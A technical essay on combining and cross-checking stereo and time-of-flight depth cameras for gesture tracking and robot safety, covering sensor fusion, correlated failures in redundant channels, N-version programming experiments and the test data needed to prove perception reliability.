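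The cameras also have to record at the same moment. Two unsynchronised cameras recording at 30 frames a second can be up to 17 milliseconds apart, enough time for a hand moving at 1 m/s to travel 17 mm. Marin and colleagues synchronised their devices in software and considered this precise enough because their users held each gesture still. *Ego-Exo 3D Hand Tracking in the Wild with a Mobile Multi-Camera Rig* (2025) used hardware signals to synchronise ten cameras for tracking moving hands. Exposing infrared depth cameras simultaneously makes their readings comparable but also lets their light interfere.

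Software can now project one depth map into the other camera's view. Let K be the matrix that holds a camera's focal length and image centre. A pixel at (u, v) with depth d corresponds to a point P in space, and the second camera, with matrix K′, sees that point at (u′, v′) with depth d′:

P = d K⁻¹(u, v, 1), P′ = RP + t, d′(u′, v′, 1) = K′P′.

Suppose a time-of-flight camera hangs 10 cm to one side of the workbench's stereo camera, both point straight down, and both have a focal length of 800 pixels. Between the two views, the bench at 1.20 m shifts by 67 pixels and the hand at 0.90 m by 89. No single shift aligns both, so the software has to shift each reading according to its depth. This leaves a strip 22 pixels wide with no readings on one side of the hand. On the other side, readings of the bench overlap the hand, because the time-of-flight camera sees a part of the bench that the hand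 hides from the stereo camera. Unless the software removes these readings, a comparison will show a disagreement of 30 cm there even though both cameras are correct.

Keeping only the nearest reading at each pixel isn't enough when the resolutions differ. In *High-Resolution Depth Maps Based on TOF-Stereo Fusion*, Gandhi, Čech and Horaud (2012) had one time-of-flight reading for every 78 pixels of the colour images, so background readings could land in the gaps between foreground readings. They discarded background readings where readings crowded together within a 5-by-5-pixel window, as well as readings from very dark areas. The two rules typically removed 10 to 15% of the readings. Calibration errors of up to 2 or 3 pixels remained, and in the example stereo camera a disparity error of that size would change the measured depth of the bench by about 30 to 45 mm.

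### Deciding how far to trust each pixel

Depth errors vary greatly within one image, so most methods give each pixel a confidence value. Meuleman and colleagues calculated theirs for the time-of-flight sensor by multiplying three scores. The first falls when little light returns, and the third falls where depth changes abruptly, since pixels at edges mix two distances. The second compares the distances measured at the sensor's two modulation frequencies, 20 and 100 MHz:

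exp(−(d₂₀ − d₁₀₀)²/(2σ_d²)), with σ_d = 0.05 m.

If the distances measured at the two frequencies differ by 5 cm, the score is 0.61, and if they differ by 15 cm, it is 0.01. This small cross-check within one sensor can reveal errors that depend on the frequency, but a mirror gives the same wrong distance at both frequencies.

Stereo offers different clues. Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020), in *Self-adapting confidence estimation for stereo*, describe several:

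- Left-right consistency. The software matches the left image to the right, then the right to the left, and distrusts pixels where the two disparities differ by more than about one pixel.
- Peak ratio. It compares the best match with the runner-up. For the bench with rows of identical holes, the two are almost equally good, so confidence is low.
- Neighbour agreement. It counts how many nearby pixels have nearly the same disparity.
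- Uniqueness. It distrusts pixels in the left image that claim the same pixel in the right.

Neighbour agreement would fail for the smooth glove. If the software has filled in the glove's depth from the surrounding bench, each pixel's depth matches its neighbours' and looks reliable. The peak ratio might expose the error, but it requires the matching scores, and many commercial stereo cameras output only the finished depth map.

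Manufacturers often supply their own confidence value with depth readings. In *MobiFuse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the value that Android phones attach to time-of-flight readings, which has eight levels and depends mainly on how much infrared light returns. They collected 500 depth images with a Huawei P40 Pro and a Samsung S20+. Large errors were more common at low confidence, but the value was a poor guide to the error of any single pixel. Some pixels at the lowest level were off by only 10 mm, and some at the highest level were off by 60 mm. A strong signal can still give a wrong depth if it combines light from two surfaces or if the light took an indirect path.

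Zhang and colleagues replaced this value with two small neural networks that sort each pixel into one of eight error ranges, from under 5 mm to over 100 mm. The network for the time-of-flight sensor uses the depth map, from which it can detect distance, edges and surface angle, all of which affected the error in their tests. It chose the correct range for 80.4% of pixels, and the stereo network did so for 70.3%. A machine that relies on these estimates is again relying on learned perception, though for a narrower task than finding hands.

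### Merging the readings

If the errors are independent and their standard deviations known, the best weighted average gives each reading a weight of one over its variance:

z = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²)/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

At 5 m, the example stereo camera has an error of 65 mm, and we assume 20 mm for the time-of-flight camera. The weights are then about 9% for stereo and 91% for time-of-flight, and the merged reading has an error of 19.1 mm, hardly better than the time-of-flight camera alone. The merged reading is also almost as affected by that camera's wrong readings. If a person stands at 4.40 m and the time-of-flight camera measures the wall behind them at 5.00 m, the merged distance is 4.95 m, even though the stereo reading was right.

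Weighted averaging is a form of late fusion, in which each sensor produces a complete depth map before the maps are combined. *Fusion of Range and Stereo Data for High-Resolution Scene-Modeling* (Evangelidis, Hansard and Horaud, 2015) reports that most methods merge the data earlier, during stereo matching.

Gandhi and colleagues did this by treating time-of-flight readings as seeds, or starting points for matching. Each reading, projected into both colour images, proposes a pair of matching pixels. The software takes the best-scoring pair, examines the four pixels around it and tries disparities within one pixel of the seed's. Matches that score well enough become new seeds, and the process continues until none are left. The score for a disparity d is

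exp(−E(d) − (d − d_p)²/(2σ_p²)),

where E(d) measures how much the two image patches differ, d_p is the disparity that the time-of-flight readings predict, and σ_p sets how strongly the prediction counts. On a patterned surface, E(d) changes sharply with d and the images decide the match. On a blank wall, E(d) is about the same everywhere and the time-of-flight prediction decides.

They tested the method on three difficult scenes from Middlebury, a standard collection of stereo images, and got 95.3 to 98.2% of the visible pixels right to within one pixel of disparity. But they simulated the time-of-flight camera by copying every tenth pixel of the true depth map, without noise. Interpolating between those samples alone gave 92.1 to 96.0%. Evangelidis and colleagues say that with noisy readings, the method tends to spread the sensor's errors to neighbouring pixels. Their own version adjusts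 the weight given to each sensor according to the texture of the scene and the geometry of the cameras.

Neural networks can also merge the readings. Meuleman and colleagues used a stereo network that scores every possible match, and they raised the scores of matches that the time-of-flight readings supported, in proportion to the readings' confidence. The average error fell from 35 mm with stereo alone to 24 mm. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors much more weight, fell from 1,078 mm to 51 mm, so the main benefit was removing a few enormous mismatches. However, they took the true distances from an Azure Kinect, which is also a time-of-flight camera, so any error it shares with the phone's sensor counts as correct.

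MobiFuse feeds the stereo and time-of-flight depth maps, along with its error estimates, into a network that produces the final map. The network's average error was 32.6 mm, 25% lower than the 43.6 mm from a simple rule that uses stereo only where the time-of-flight map has holes. On eight scenes that other researchers had recorded with different cameras, the network's error was 38.6 mm, only 7% lower than the rule's 41.7 mm. The first test was probably easier for the network because Zhang and colleagues picked the 100 test images at random from about 2,500 taken in 150 places, and most of those places must also have supplied training images.

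Early merging makes a later cross-check much less informative. On a blank wall, the seeded stereo map largely repeats the time-of-flight readings, so the two would agree there whether or not the readings were right. The phone system of Meuleman and colleagues has a similar dependence, because it uses time-of-flight readings to calibrate the stereo cameras. If sunlight overwhelms the time-of-flight sensor, the stereo depth suffers too.

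### Comparing the readings

A cross-check can use the same calibration, projection and error estimates, but it has to take the two depth maps before anything merges them. It flags a pixel when

|z₁ − z₂| > 3√(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference when the errors are independent. With errors of 65 mm and 20 mm, it is 68 mm, so the threshold is 204 mm, or about 0.2 m. The test easily flags the person at 4.40 m whom the time-of-flight camera missed, because the readings differ by 0.60 m. At the workbench, where each camera's error was 2 cm, the formula gives 8.5 cm, close to the 10 cm limit chosen there.

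At 5 m, the test would overlook a hand held 15 cm in front of a wall if one camera missed it. Lowering the threshold to catch the hand would produce many more false alarms. Even at three standard deviations, normally distributed errors exceed the threshold at 0.27% of pixels, or about 830 in a 640 by 480 depth map. Software can respond only to connected groups of pixels, but this helps less than it would if each pixel's error were independent. Stereo matches overlapping patches of the image, so its errors come in clumps.

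The error estimates matter as much in the cross-check as in merging, but here a large estimate can hide a missed person. Suppose the time-of-flight signal from the person's coat is weak and the software raises σ₂ from 20 mm to 300 mm. This is sensible for merging, because the doubtful reading now gets little weight. In the cross-check, however, it raises the threshold to 0.92 m, so the missed person no longer triggers a flag. The software should mark such a pixel as unchecked, not as one where the cameras agree.

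Misalignment adds errors that the formula leaves out. A sideways error of 9 mm barely changes the depth reading on the flat bench, but it changes the reading by 9 mm on a surface sloping at 45 degrees. At the edge of a hand, it can lead the check to compare skin with the bench. Designers can ignore a narrow band around every edge, but a band of 10 mm on each side would cover an entire finger. A pixel-by-pixel check therefore works much better on a palm or forearm than on a fingertip.

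### What gesture systems combine

Most gesture systems measure depth in only one way. *A Methodological and Structural Review of Hand Gesture Recognition* (2024) lists time-of-flight cameras, the Kinect, RealSense cameras and the Leap Motion as alternative sources of depth data. Systems with several depth sensors often use identical ones, because their designers want to see fingers that the rest of the hand hides.

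In DuoDepth, Chugunov and Zakhor mounted two identical Intel RealSense D415 active stereo cameras at right angles to each other. They recorded ten static gestures 1,005 times each. The gesture faced the left camera in a third of the recordings, the right camera in another third, and neither camera in the rest. Each recording produced two point clouds, or sets of measured points in space, for a total of 20,100. They used 80% of the data to train neural networks and the rest to test them.

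With one camera, the networks recognised about 88% of the gestures. Merging the two point clouds into one before recognition raised this to 92.8%, with 39.2% fewer misclassifications. The best design learned a separate alignment for each point cloud before combining them, and reached 94.5%, with 53.4% fewer misclassifications than with one camera. The single-camera baseline was deliberately hard, since two thirds of the gestures faced away from the camera.

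A third design extracted features from each point cloud separately and then combined the features, reaching 93.8% accuracy. Keeping the sensors' data separate for longer made this design less sensitive to misalignment. Chugunov and Zakhor tested this by rotating the two point clouds by random amounts to imitate poor calibration. At the largest setting, 20 degrees, the design still recognised 84.9% of the gestures, while the one that merged the clouds first fell to 31.3%.

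Two cameras of the same kind solve the problem of hidden fingers but share the same physical weaknesses. Both D415s project infrared dots and match them in the same way, so a black glove that absorbs the dots weakens the signal in both, whatever the angle, and their agreement about the glove is little evidence that either is right. *Hand Gesture Recognition with Multiple Leap Motion Devices*, by Kiselev, Khlamov and Chuvilin, uses three Leap Motions to see around the hand and has the same limitation.

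*Hand Gesture Recognition with Leap Motion and Kinect Devices* (2014), the first version of a method by Marin and colleagues, combined data from two different devices. It processed each device's data separately and gave the results to one classifier. Fourteen people made ten gestures ten times each. The classifier recognised 80.9% of the 1,400 gestures from the Leap Motion's data, 89.7% from the Kinect's and 91.3% from both. Both devices triangulate, the Leap Motion with two infrared cameras and the Kinect with a projected pattern, so the study did not include a time-of-flight sensor.

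Marin and colleagues didn't test the Leap Motion and the Kinect as a cross-check, but their figures can be used to estimate how many false alarms one would have raised. The Leap Motion's data led to about 268 wrong answers and the Kinect's to about 144. The Leap Motion must therefore have been wrong on at least 124 gestures that the Kinect got right, and comparing the two would have raised a false alarm on each. When a checking sensor is much less accurate than the main one, many of its alarms are false.

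In the 2016 version, the Kinect's software searched for the hand only within 10 cm of the palm position reported by the Leap Motion. This cut the time needed to find the hand from 46 milliseconds to a few, and made recognition more reliable when other objects were closer to the camera than the hand. Accuracy was now 96.35% with the Kinect's data and 96.5% with data from both devices, a difference of two gestures in 1,400. The devices were also no longer independent, because if the Leap Motion put the palm in the wrong place, the Kinect's software would look there too.

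Headsets, now an important use of hand tracking, also rely mainly on cameras. *WristPP* (2026) describes head-mounted cameras as the basis of commercial systems such as the Meta Quest, and notes that even several cameras struggle to see hands resting beside the body. Apple's Vision Pro has a second kind of depth sensor, laser-based LiDAR. According to MacRumors (2023), the LiDAR measures objects in the room, while infrared lamps help the cameras track hands in dim light. UploadVR's *Apple Vision Pro Full Specs, Features & Details* (2024) also describes the LiDAR as a tool for mapping the surroundings. On these descriptions, the cameras and LiDAR complement each other, but neither is used to check the other's readings of a hand.

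*MEgoVista* (2026) comes closer to a comparison. It reconstructs hand movements from a head-worn device whose central camera forms one stereo pair with a camera on the left and another with a camera on the right. The neural network FoundationStereo produces a depth map and a confidence value for each pair, and the software chooses between them and merges them. It then excludes doubtful observations, such as those with missing or widely scattered depth values. Its finger positions differed from those of a separate motion-capture system by 4.29 mm on average, after the researchers corrected for hand size and wrist orientation. The two depth maps are far from independent because they share a camera, a network and a measurement principle.

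*mmEgoHand* (2025) uses a head-mounted radar and motion sensor, which rely on different physics from cameras. It offers these sensors as an alternative to cameras, partly for privacy, and not as a check on cameras.

### How often stereo and time-of-flight err together

Phones provide better evidence than gesture systems because some have both stereo cameras and a time-of-flight sensor. Before building MobiFuse, Zhang and colleagues collected more than 100 sets of depth maps and compared both sensors' errors at every pixel. They counted an error above 60 mm as large. Both sensors were within that limit on 61% of pixels, one sensor alone on 15%, the other alone on 20%, and neither on 4%. The table lists these figures by sensor.

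| | Second sensor within 60 mm | Second sensor off by more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor within 60 mm | 61% | 20% | 81% |
| First sensor off by more | 15% | 4% | 19% |
| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues use these figures to argue for merging, since at least one sensor was right on 96% of pixels. The same figures allow a calculation that they don't make. The first sensor was wrong on 19% of pixels and the second on 24%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on

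0.19 × 0.24 = 4.6%

of pixels. The observed 4% is slightly lower, so the errors look nearly uncorrelated. Where the first sensor was wrong, the second was also wrong 21% of the time, compared with 25% where the first was right.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use one sensor to check the other. If each percentage could be off by half a point, both sensors were wrong on 3.5 to 4.5% of pixels, which ranges from about three quarters of the rate predicted for independent errors to almost exactly that rate. Rounding is therefore too small to hide a strong tendency for the sensors to fail together.

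The choice of scenes matters more. The data set that Zhang and colleagues built for MobiFuse consists of indoor places such as offices, bedrooms and corridors. The materials they list include plastic, wood, fabric, ceramics and metal, but not glass, on which both methods fail. They tested sunlight and found it added at most 2 mm to the largest time-of-flight error within the sensor's effective range. Meuleman and colleagues, who used a Samsung phone with the same model of sensor, call its readings unreliable in direct daylight. Both results may be right if strong sunlight mainly shortens the effective range, but then an average over indoor pixels is a poor guide to the error in a car park at noon.

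The reference measurements are another weakness. To establish the true distances for the data set, Zhang and colleagues used an Intel RealSense D435i, with a laser range finder to correct the edges of objects. The D435i is an active stereo camera, so it triangulates like the phone's stereo cameras and emits infrared like its time-of-flight sensor. If all three measure the distance to a reflection instead of the object, the pixel is counted as correct for both phone sensors. If the D435i and the phone's stereo cameras make the same mistake, the time-of-flight reading is counted as wrong, even when it alone was correct. Errors in the reference can also inflate the number of shared errors by making both phone sensors appear wrong when both are right. The D435i's stated error of up to 2% amounts to 40 mm at 2 m, two thirds of the error allowed for a reading to count as correct.

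An average over all pixels can also hide opposite patterns. Stereo fails on a blank wall where time-of-flight works, and the reverse is often true on a dark patterned surface, so in both cases joint errors are rarer than they would be by chance. Edges make joint errors more common. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 80% of time-of-flight pixels at the edges of objects lost their depth and 15% had errors above 80 mm, and the researchers say stereo also struggles with intricate outlines. If edges made up a tenth of all pixels and both sensors failed on a third of those, edges alone would account for 3.3 of the 4 percentage points. A hand with spread fingers consists largely of edges, so the two sensors may fail together on it far more often than on the furniture around it.

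The 60 mm limit also affects the answer. Errors slightly above it may come from ordinary noise, which has separate causes in the two sensors. Missing a hand at the workbench means an error of 300 mm, and errors that large are more likely to come from surfaces such as glass and mirrors that cause errors in both methods. The limit also does not match what a cross-check would detect. If two readings are off by 50 mm and 70 mm in the same direction, only the second exceeds the limit, but the readings differ by just 20 mm. Two readings that are both badly wrong may differ enough to raise an alarm.

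## How much a second channel is worth when failures are correlated

On phones, stereo and time-of-flight sensors gave large errors at the same pixel about as often as expected by chance. But those errors were common, and safety engineers worry more about rare ones, such as both channels missing the same hand. When failures are rare, even a slight tendency to fail together removes most of the benefit of a second channel.

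### The chance that both channels fail

Suppose the colour channel and the depth channel above the workbench each miss one hand in 10,000, so p = 10⁻⁴. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the same figure, one failure in 10,000 demands, as the requirement for the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The arm stops if either channel reports a hand, so a hand is in danger only if both channels miss it. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is p² = 10⁻⁸, or one hand in 100 million.

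Let F₁ be 1 if the first channel fails and 0 if it works, and let F₂ record the same for the second. The error correlation ρ is the Pearson correlation between F₁ and F₂. Each has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²)/(p(1 − p)).

Solving for the joint probability, and treating 1 − p as 1 because p is small, gives

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

If each channel misses a hand with probability p = 10⁻⁴, a correlation of just 0.01 between their failures raises the probability that both miss it to about 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸, or about one in a million. That is about 100 times the probability if the failures were independent. Over a million hands, each channel misses about 100, and both miss the same hand about once.

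The chance that the second channel fails when the first has failed is the joint probability divided by p, which is about ρ + p. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) points out that this is about ρ when p is much smaller than ρ. The second channel therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of at most about 1/ρ, as the table shows for p = 10⁻⁴.

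| Error correlation ρ | Both miss the same hand | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | about 1 in a million | about 100 times |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 10 times |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 20,000 | about 2 times |

Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the channels. If engineers make both channels ten times as reliable, joint misses become 100 times rarer under independence, but only ten times rarer if ρ stays at 0.01.

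Negative correlation can't compensate for much of this. The probability that both channels miss can't fall below zero, so with p = 10⁻⁴ the lowest possible ρ is about −0.0001. Two channels that never miss the same hand improve on independence by only one joint miss in 100 million hands. The phone measurements give a ρ of about −0.03, which is possible only because each sensor was wrong on roughly a fifth of the pixels, so we can't infer much from them about failures that happen once in 10,000 scenes.

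### Some scenes are harder for everyone

Engineers might expect two channels to fail independently if separate teams build them. Software researchers examined this idea long before learned perception, in a technique called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the machine runs all versions at once and settles any differences by vote.

If a program has a bug that gives a wrong answer for some input, it gives the same wrong answer every time it receives that input, and so does a typical trained network. Littlewood and colleagues explain that probability still applies because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive.

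Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, used this to show why separately written versions fail together. Imagine all the programs that different teams might write from one specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. This share measures how difficult the input is. If an engineer picks two versions at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

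P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice independently written programs fail together more often than independent failures would.

For example, suppose one hand in 100 appears in poor light, and each channel independently misses 1% of those hands and none of the others. Each channel then misses one hand in 10,000 overall, and both miss the same hand with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶. This is the ρ = 0.01 case again, even though the channels share no fault and each is right 99% of the time in poor light.

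The most difficult input limits the correlation. If no input causes more than a share m of the possible channels to fail, the difficulty θ never exceeds m, so θ² is at most mθ and the probability that both channels fail is at most mp. If m is 1%, ρ is at most about 0.01. A mirror causes nearly every optical depth camera to fail, so for those cameras m is close to 1 and the bound barely restricts ρ. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, by Bishop and Strigini, examines what engineers can conclude when, as is usual, they don't know the difficulty of every input.

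Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed two development methods, A and B, which may find different inputs difficult. The joint probability becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. This is the best argument for combining sensors with different weaknesses, such as stereo and time-of-flight.

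A rare type of object that both channels miss can make the covariance of their misses positive, even if their other misses never coincide. Suppose a stereo channel and a time-of-flight channel each miss one object in 10,000. If they never miss the same object, the covariance is −10⁻⁸. But if one object in a million is a mirror or a sheet of clear glass that both channels miss, the probability that both miss an object is 10⁻⁶, and the covariance is positive.

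Testing can also make channels more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. For instance, if two teams test on the same set of images, both will fix the problems those images expose and may leave others unfixed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

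*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked alone from the same specification to write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Twenty-seven programs passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, which were different for each program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already come through several million tests.

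The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected in the whole experiment, and eight failed together on two inputs.

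The correlation varied widely between pairs of programs. Many pairs never failed together, but one Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs on which one Virginia program failed. The Irvine program failed 936 times in all, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. These counts give a ρ of about 0.59.

Some of the programs shared mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one did not account for both ways three points can lie on a straight line, with the middle point of the calculation either between the other two or at one end. Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to gaps in the students' mathematics, since the specification was clear in both cases.

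Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the experiment as evidence against the technique. They objected that it was a class project with a small problem, inadequate testing and no proper development rules. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

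In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, well below the rates their critics had published. They pointed out that the six-program study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided, which matters because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one their critics recommended, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. One of the critics had taken part in that study.

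The reply is convincing on independence, which was all that Knight and Leveson claimed to have tested. The size of the effect is less certain. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests that the launch problem may be close to a worst case because it joins many conditions with a logical "or". A mistake in one condition changes the result only when all the other conditions are false, so programs with unrelated mistakes fail on the same inputs.

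Counting misses per video frame creates a similar effect in perception. A channel can miss a hand only in a frame that contains one, so the misses of two unrelated channels appear correlated over a video that mostly shows an empty bench. Counting misses per hand removes this source of correlation.

Bishop also reports how much N-version programming helped in other experiments. In the NASA study, a vote among three programs failed about a quarter as often as a single program. In a later flight-control experiment with fewer shared faults, the average improvement was about 13-fold. Redundancy helped in both, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently.

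The experiments show that using separate teams is not enough to make failures independent. They can't establish how much a different sensor would help, because these programs all received identical inputs, while a camera and a depth sensor receive different signals from the same scene.

### Voting on misses and ghosts

A machine with several channels needs a rule for combining their reports. In k-out-of-n voting, it responds to an object if at least k of its n channels report one. A low k reduces misses but increases false detections, and a high k does the reverse.

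The table gives results for three channels that each miss 1% of real objects and report a ghost in 1% of empty scenes. The columns for ρ = 0.1 use the beta-binomial model, in which difficulty varies from scene to scene. It is one of two models that Berk and colleagues apply to correlated sensors.

| Channels needed to report an object | Misses, independent | Ghosts, independent | Misses, ρ = 0.1 | Ghosts, ρ = 0.1 |
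|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 0.021% | 2.69% |
| At least two of three | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| All three | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 2.69% | 0.021% |

Correlation makes misses about 200 times as frequent under the first rule and ten times as frequent under the majority rule. The first rule still produces the fewest misses, and it suits the robot arm because stopping the arm is always safe. It needs only two channels. Bishop notes that a pair that takes the safe action whenever its channels disagree can be up to three times less likely to fail dangerously than a majority vote of three.

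Knight and Leveson describe two systems that work this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red if two programs disagree. Both systems have a safe state to fall back on. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind, so its designers need to limit both false alarms and missed obstacles.

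### Do different sensors make different mistakes?

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye propose a majority vote among three subsystems, aiming for at most one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours of driving. Each subsystem uses a different technology to judge whether the situation is dangerous, and the car accepts the judgement of at least two.

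They don't assume full independence. They call two kinds of failure approximately independent if

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

for some constant c. The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three pairs of subsystems, so if each misses a danger with probability at most p per hour, the vote does so with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6cp². With c = 1, each subsystem may make each kind of mistake once in about 77,000 hours. This is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that about 10⁵ hours of test data can replace 10⁹.

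The definition of c and the earlier formula together give c ≈ 1 + ρ/p, so keeping c small requires a very low correlation. At one mistake in 77,000 hours, c stays below 2 only if ρ is below 0.000013. With ρ = 0.01, c would be nearly 800. To meet the target at that correlation, each subsystem could make each kind of mistake no more than once in about 60 million hours.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a small c because different sensors fail under different conditions. Bad weather affects a camera but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects cause errors in radar but not in a camera. Fog, heavy rain and snow disturb both a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner), so a small c is harder to justify for that pair. The researchers argue that the camera will tend to miss objects, while the lidar will tend to report ghost objects because droplets reflect its light. The two sensors would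 then seldom make the same kind of error at the same time.

Mistakes in opposite directions can prevent joint failures. Bishop describes two reactor shutdown programs in which one fault always produced a 1 and the other always a 0, so one of the programs was always right.

Fog can degrade the lidar and the camera at the same time. Its droplets reflect laser light back to the lidar, which may then report objects close to the car that aren't there. The droplets also weaken the pulse on its way to a pedestrian and back, so the reflection from a more distant pedestrian becomes too weak to detect. Software that discards reflections from fog can also discard the pedestrian's. The camera loses contrast over the same distance, so both sensors can miss the same person.

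Suppose fog is present in 1% of driving hours, and each sensor misses dangers 100 times as often in fog as in clear air. Suppose also that the two sensors' misses are independent within each condition. In units of the clear-air rate, each sensor's average miss rate is 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, and the average product of the two rates is 0.99 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.99. So c is 100.99/1.99², or about 25. If fog did not increase the lidar's miss rate, c would be 1.

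A c of 25 is tolerable because p has to fall only by a factor of 5, the square root of c. Each subsystem would have to go about 390,000 hours between mistakes of each kind instead of 77,000. Rare but very dense fog is worse. If it makes both sensors almost certain to miss a danger, it has to occur in less than one driving hour in a billion, however good the sensors are in clear air.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car to slow down in such fog. They argue that a lidar disturbed by fog will signal that high speed is dangerous, and that a false emergency stop at low speed does little harm. But under their majority rule, the camera and radar could outvote the lidar if it alone signals danger. The car needs a separate rule that lets one disturbed sensor slow the car, and the sensor has to detect that it is disturbed.

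### How much test data independence saves

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) give best-case and worst-case estimates of how many labelled camera frames it would take to show that a car's perception is safer than a human driver.

German roads had about one death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. The car should be ten times safer, and perception may account for half of the remaining risk, so perception may cause one fatal failure per 5 billion kilometres. This rate, q, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre. If the true rate were q, a test of N kilometres would pass without a failure with probability (1 − q)^N. For this probability to be below 5%, N must be at least about 3/q, or 15 billion kilometres. With one labelled frame every 10 metres, the test needs 1.5 × 10¹² frames.

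People have to mark the objects in each frame. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that this labeling would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019, at five minutes a frame and roughly the German minimum wage. Their worst case requires 15,000 times as many frames.

If two channels fail independently, each is allowed a failure rate of √q, or one failure in about 71,000 kilometres. Testing both takes 52.2 million frames, using a slightly stricter standard so that the combined conclusion still holds with 95% confidence. At the same price per frame, labelling them would cost about €40 million.

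With a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the joint failure rate is about ρp, so each channel may fail at most 100 times as often as the whole system. The test needs 36.9 billion frames, about 700 times as many as with independent channels, and labelling them would cost almost €29 billion. Gottschalk and colleagues add that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature, and the networks they tested had much higher correlations.

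The manufacturer would also have to prove that the correlation is low. To keep most of the saving, ρ must be no larger than about √q. An estimate of a correlation near zero from N observations has a standard error of about 1/√N, so the test needs

z/√N ≤ √q, or N ≥ z²/q,

where z depends on the confidence required. Gottschalk and colleagues use a z² of about 2.7 for their best case, which gives 1.35 trillion frames. Proving that the shortcut is valid takes nearly as much data as the direct test it was meant to replace.

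The system fails when both channels fail, so evidence that they seldom fail together is direct evidence about the system. If N trials contain no joint failure, the joint failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. To show that ρ is no more than 0.01 at the workbench, where p = 10⁻⁴, the engineers need to test about 3 million hands without a joint failure. The colour channel will miss about 300 of those hands, and the depth channel has to catch all 300.

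Unlabelled data can't show how often both channels miss the same object. A fleet of cars can easily collect single failures by recording when the channels disagree, but a joint miss produces no disagreement. Knight and Leveson criticised a similar shortcut in software, in which developers ran two programs on many test cases and assumed the output was right whenever the programs agreed. Having another network label the frames doesn't solve the problem either, because a miss that this network shares with both channels would count as a correct result.

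### Planning a test for correlated sensors

Berk and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to estimate a sensor's error rate. They start with a probability distribution over the rate and update it with the results of a test drive. Their example requires a 95% probability that the rate of safety-relevant errors is below one per 10 million hours. With a starting distribution that assumes very little about the sensor, a single sensor has to complete 19.2 million hours of driving without an error. If one error occurs in that time, the upper limit on the rate doubles and the sensor fails the test.

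They then consider three identical sensors with a majority vote and ask how long each sensor must be driven for the whole system to meet the target. The table sets their results beside those of Gottschalk and colleagues. The two columns use different safety targets and numbers of channels, so only the changes within each column are comparable.

| Error correlation | Gottschalk and colleagues: two channels, labelled frames | Berk and colleagues: three sensors, error-free hours |
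|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52.2 million | 40 |
| ρ = 0.0001 | not calculated | 5,900 |
| ρ = 0.01 | 36.9 billion | about 570,000 |
| Single channel | 1.5 trillion | 19.2 million |

In the right-hand column, a correlation of one in 10,000 makes the test about 150 times as long. Berk and colleagues plot the effort at ρ = 0.01 but don't state a number, so the table's figure of 570,000 hours was calculated from their formulas.

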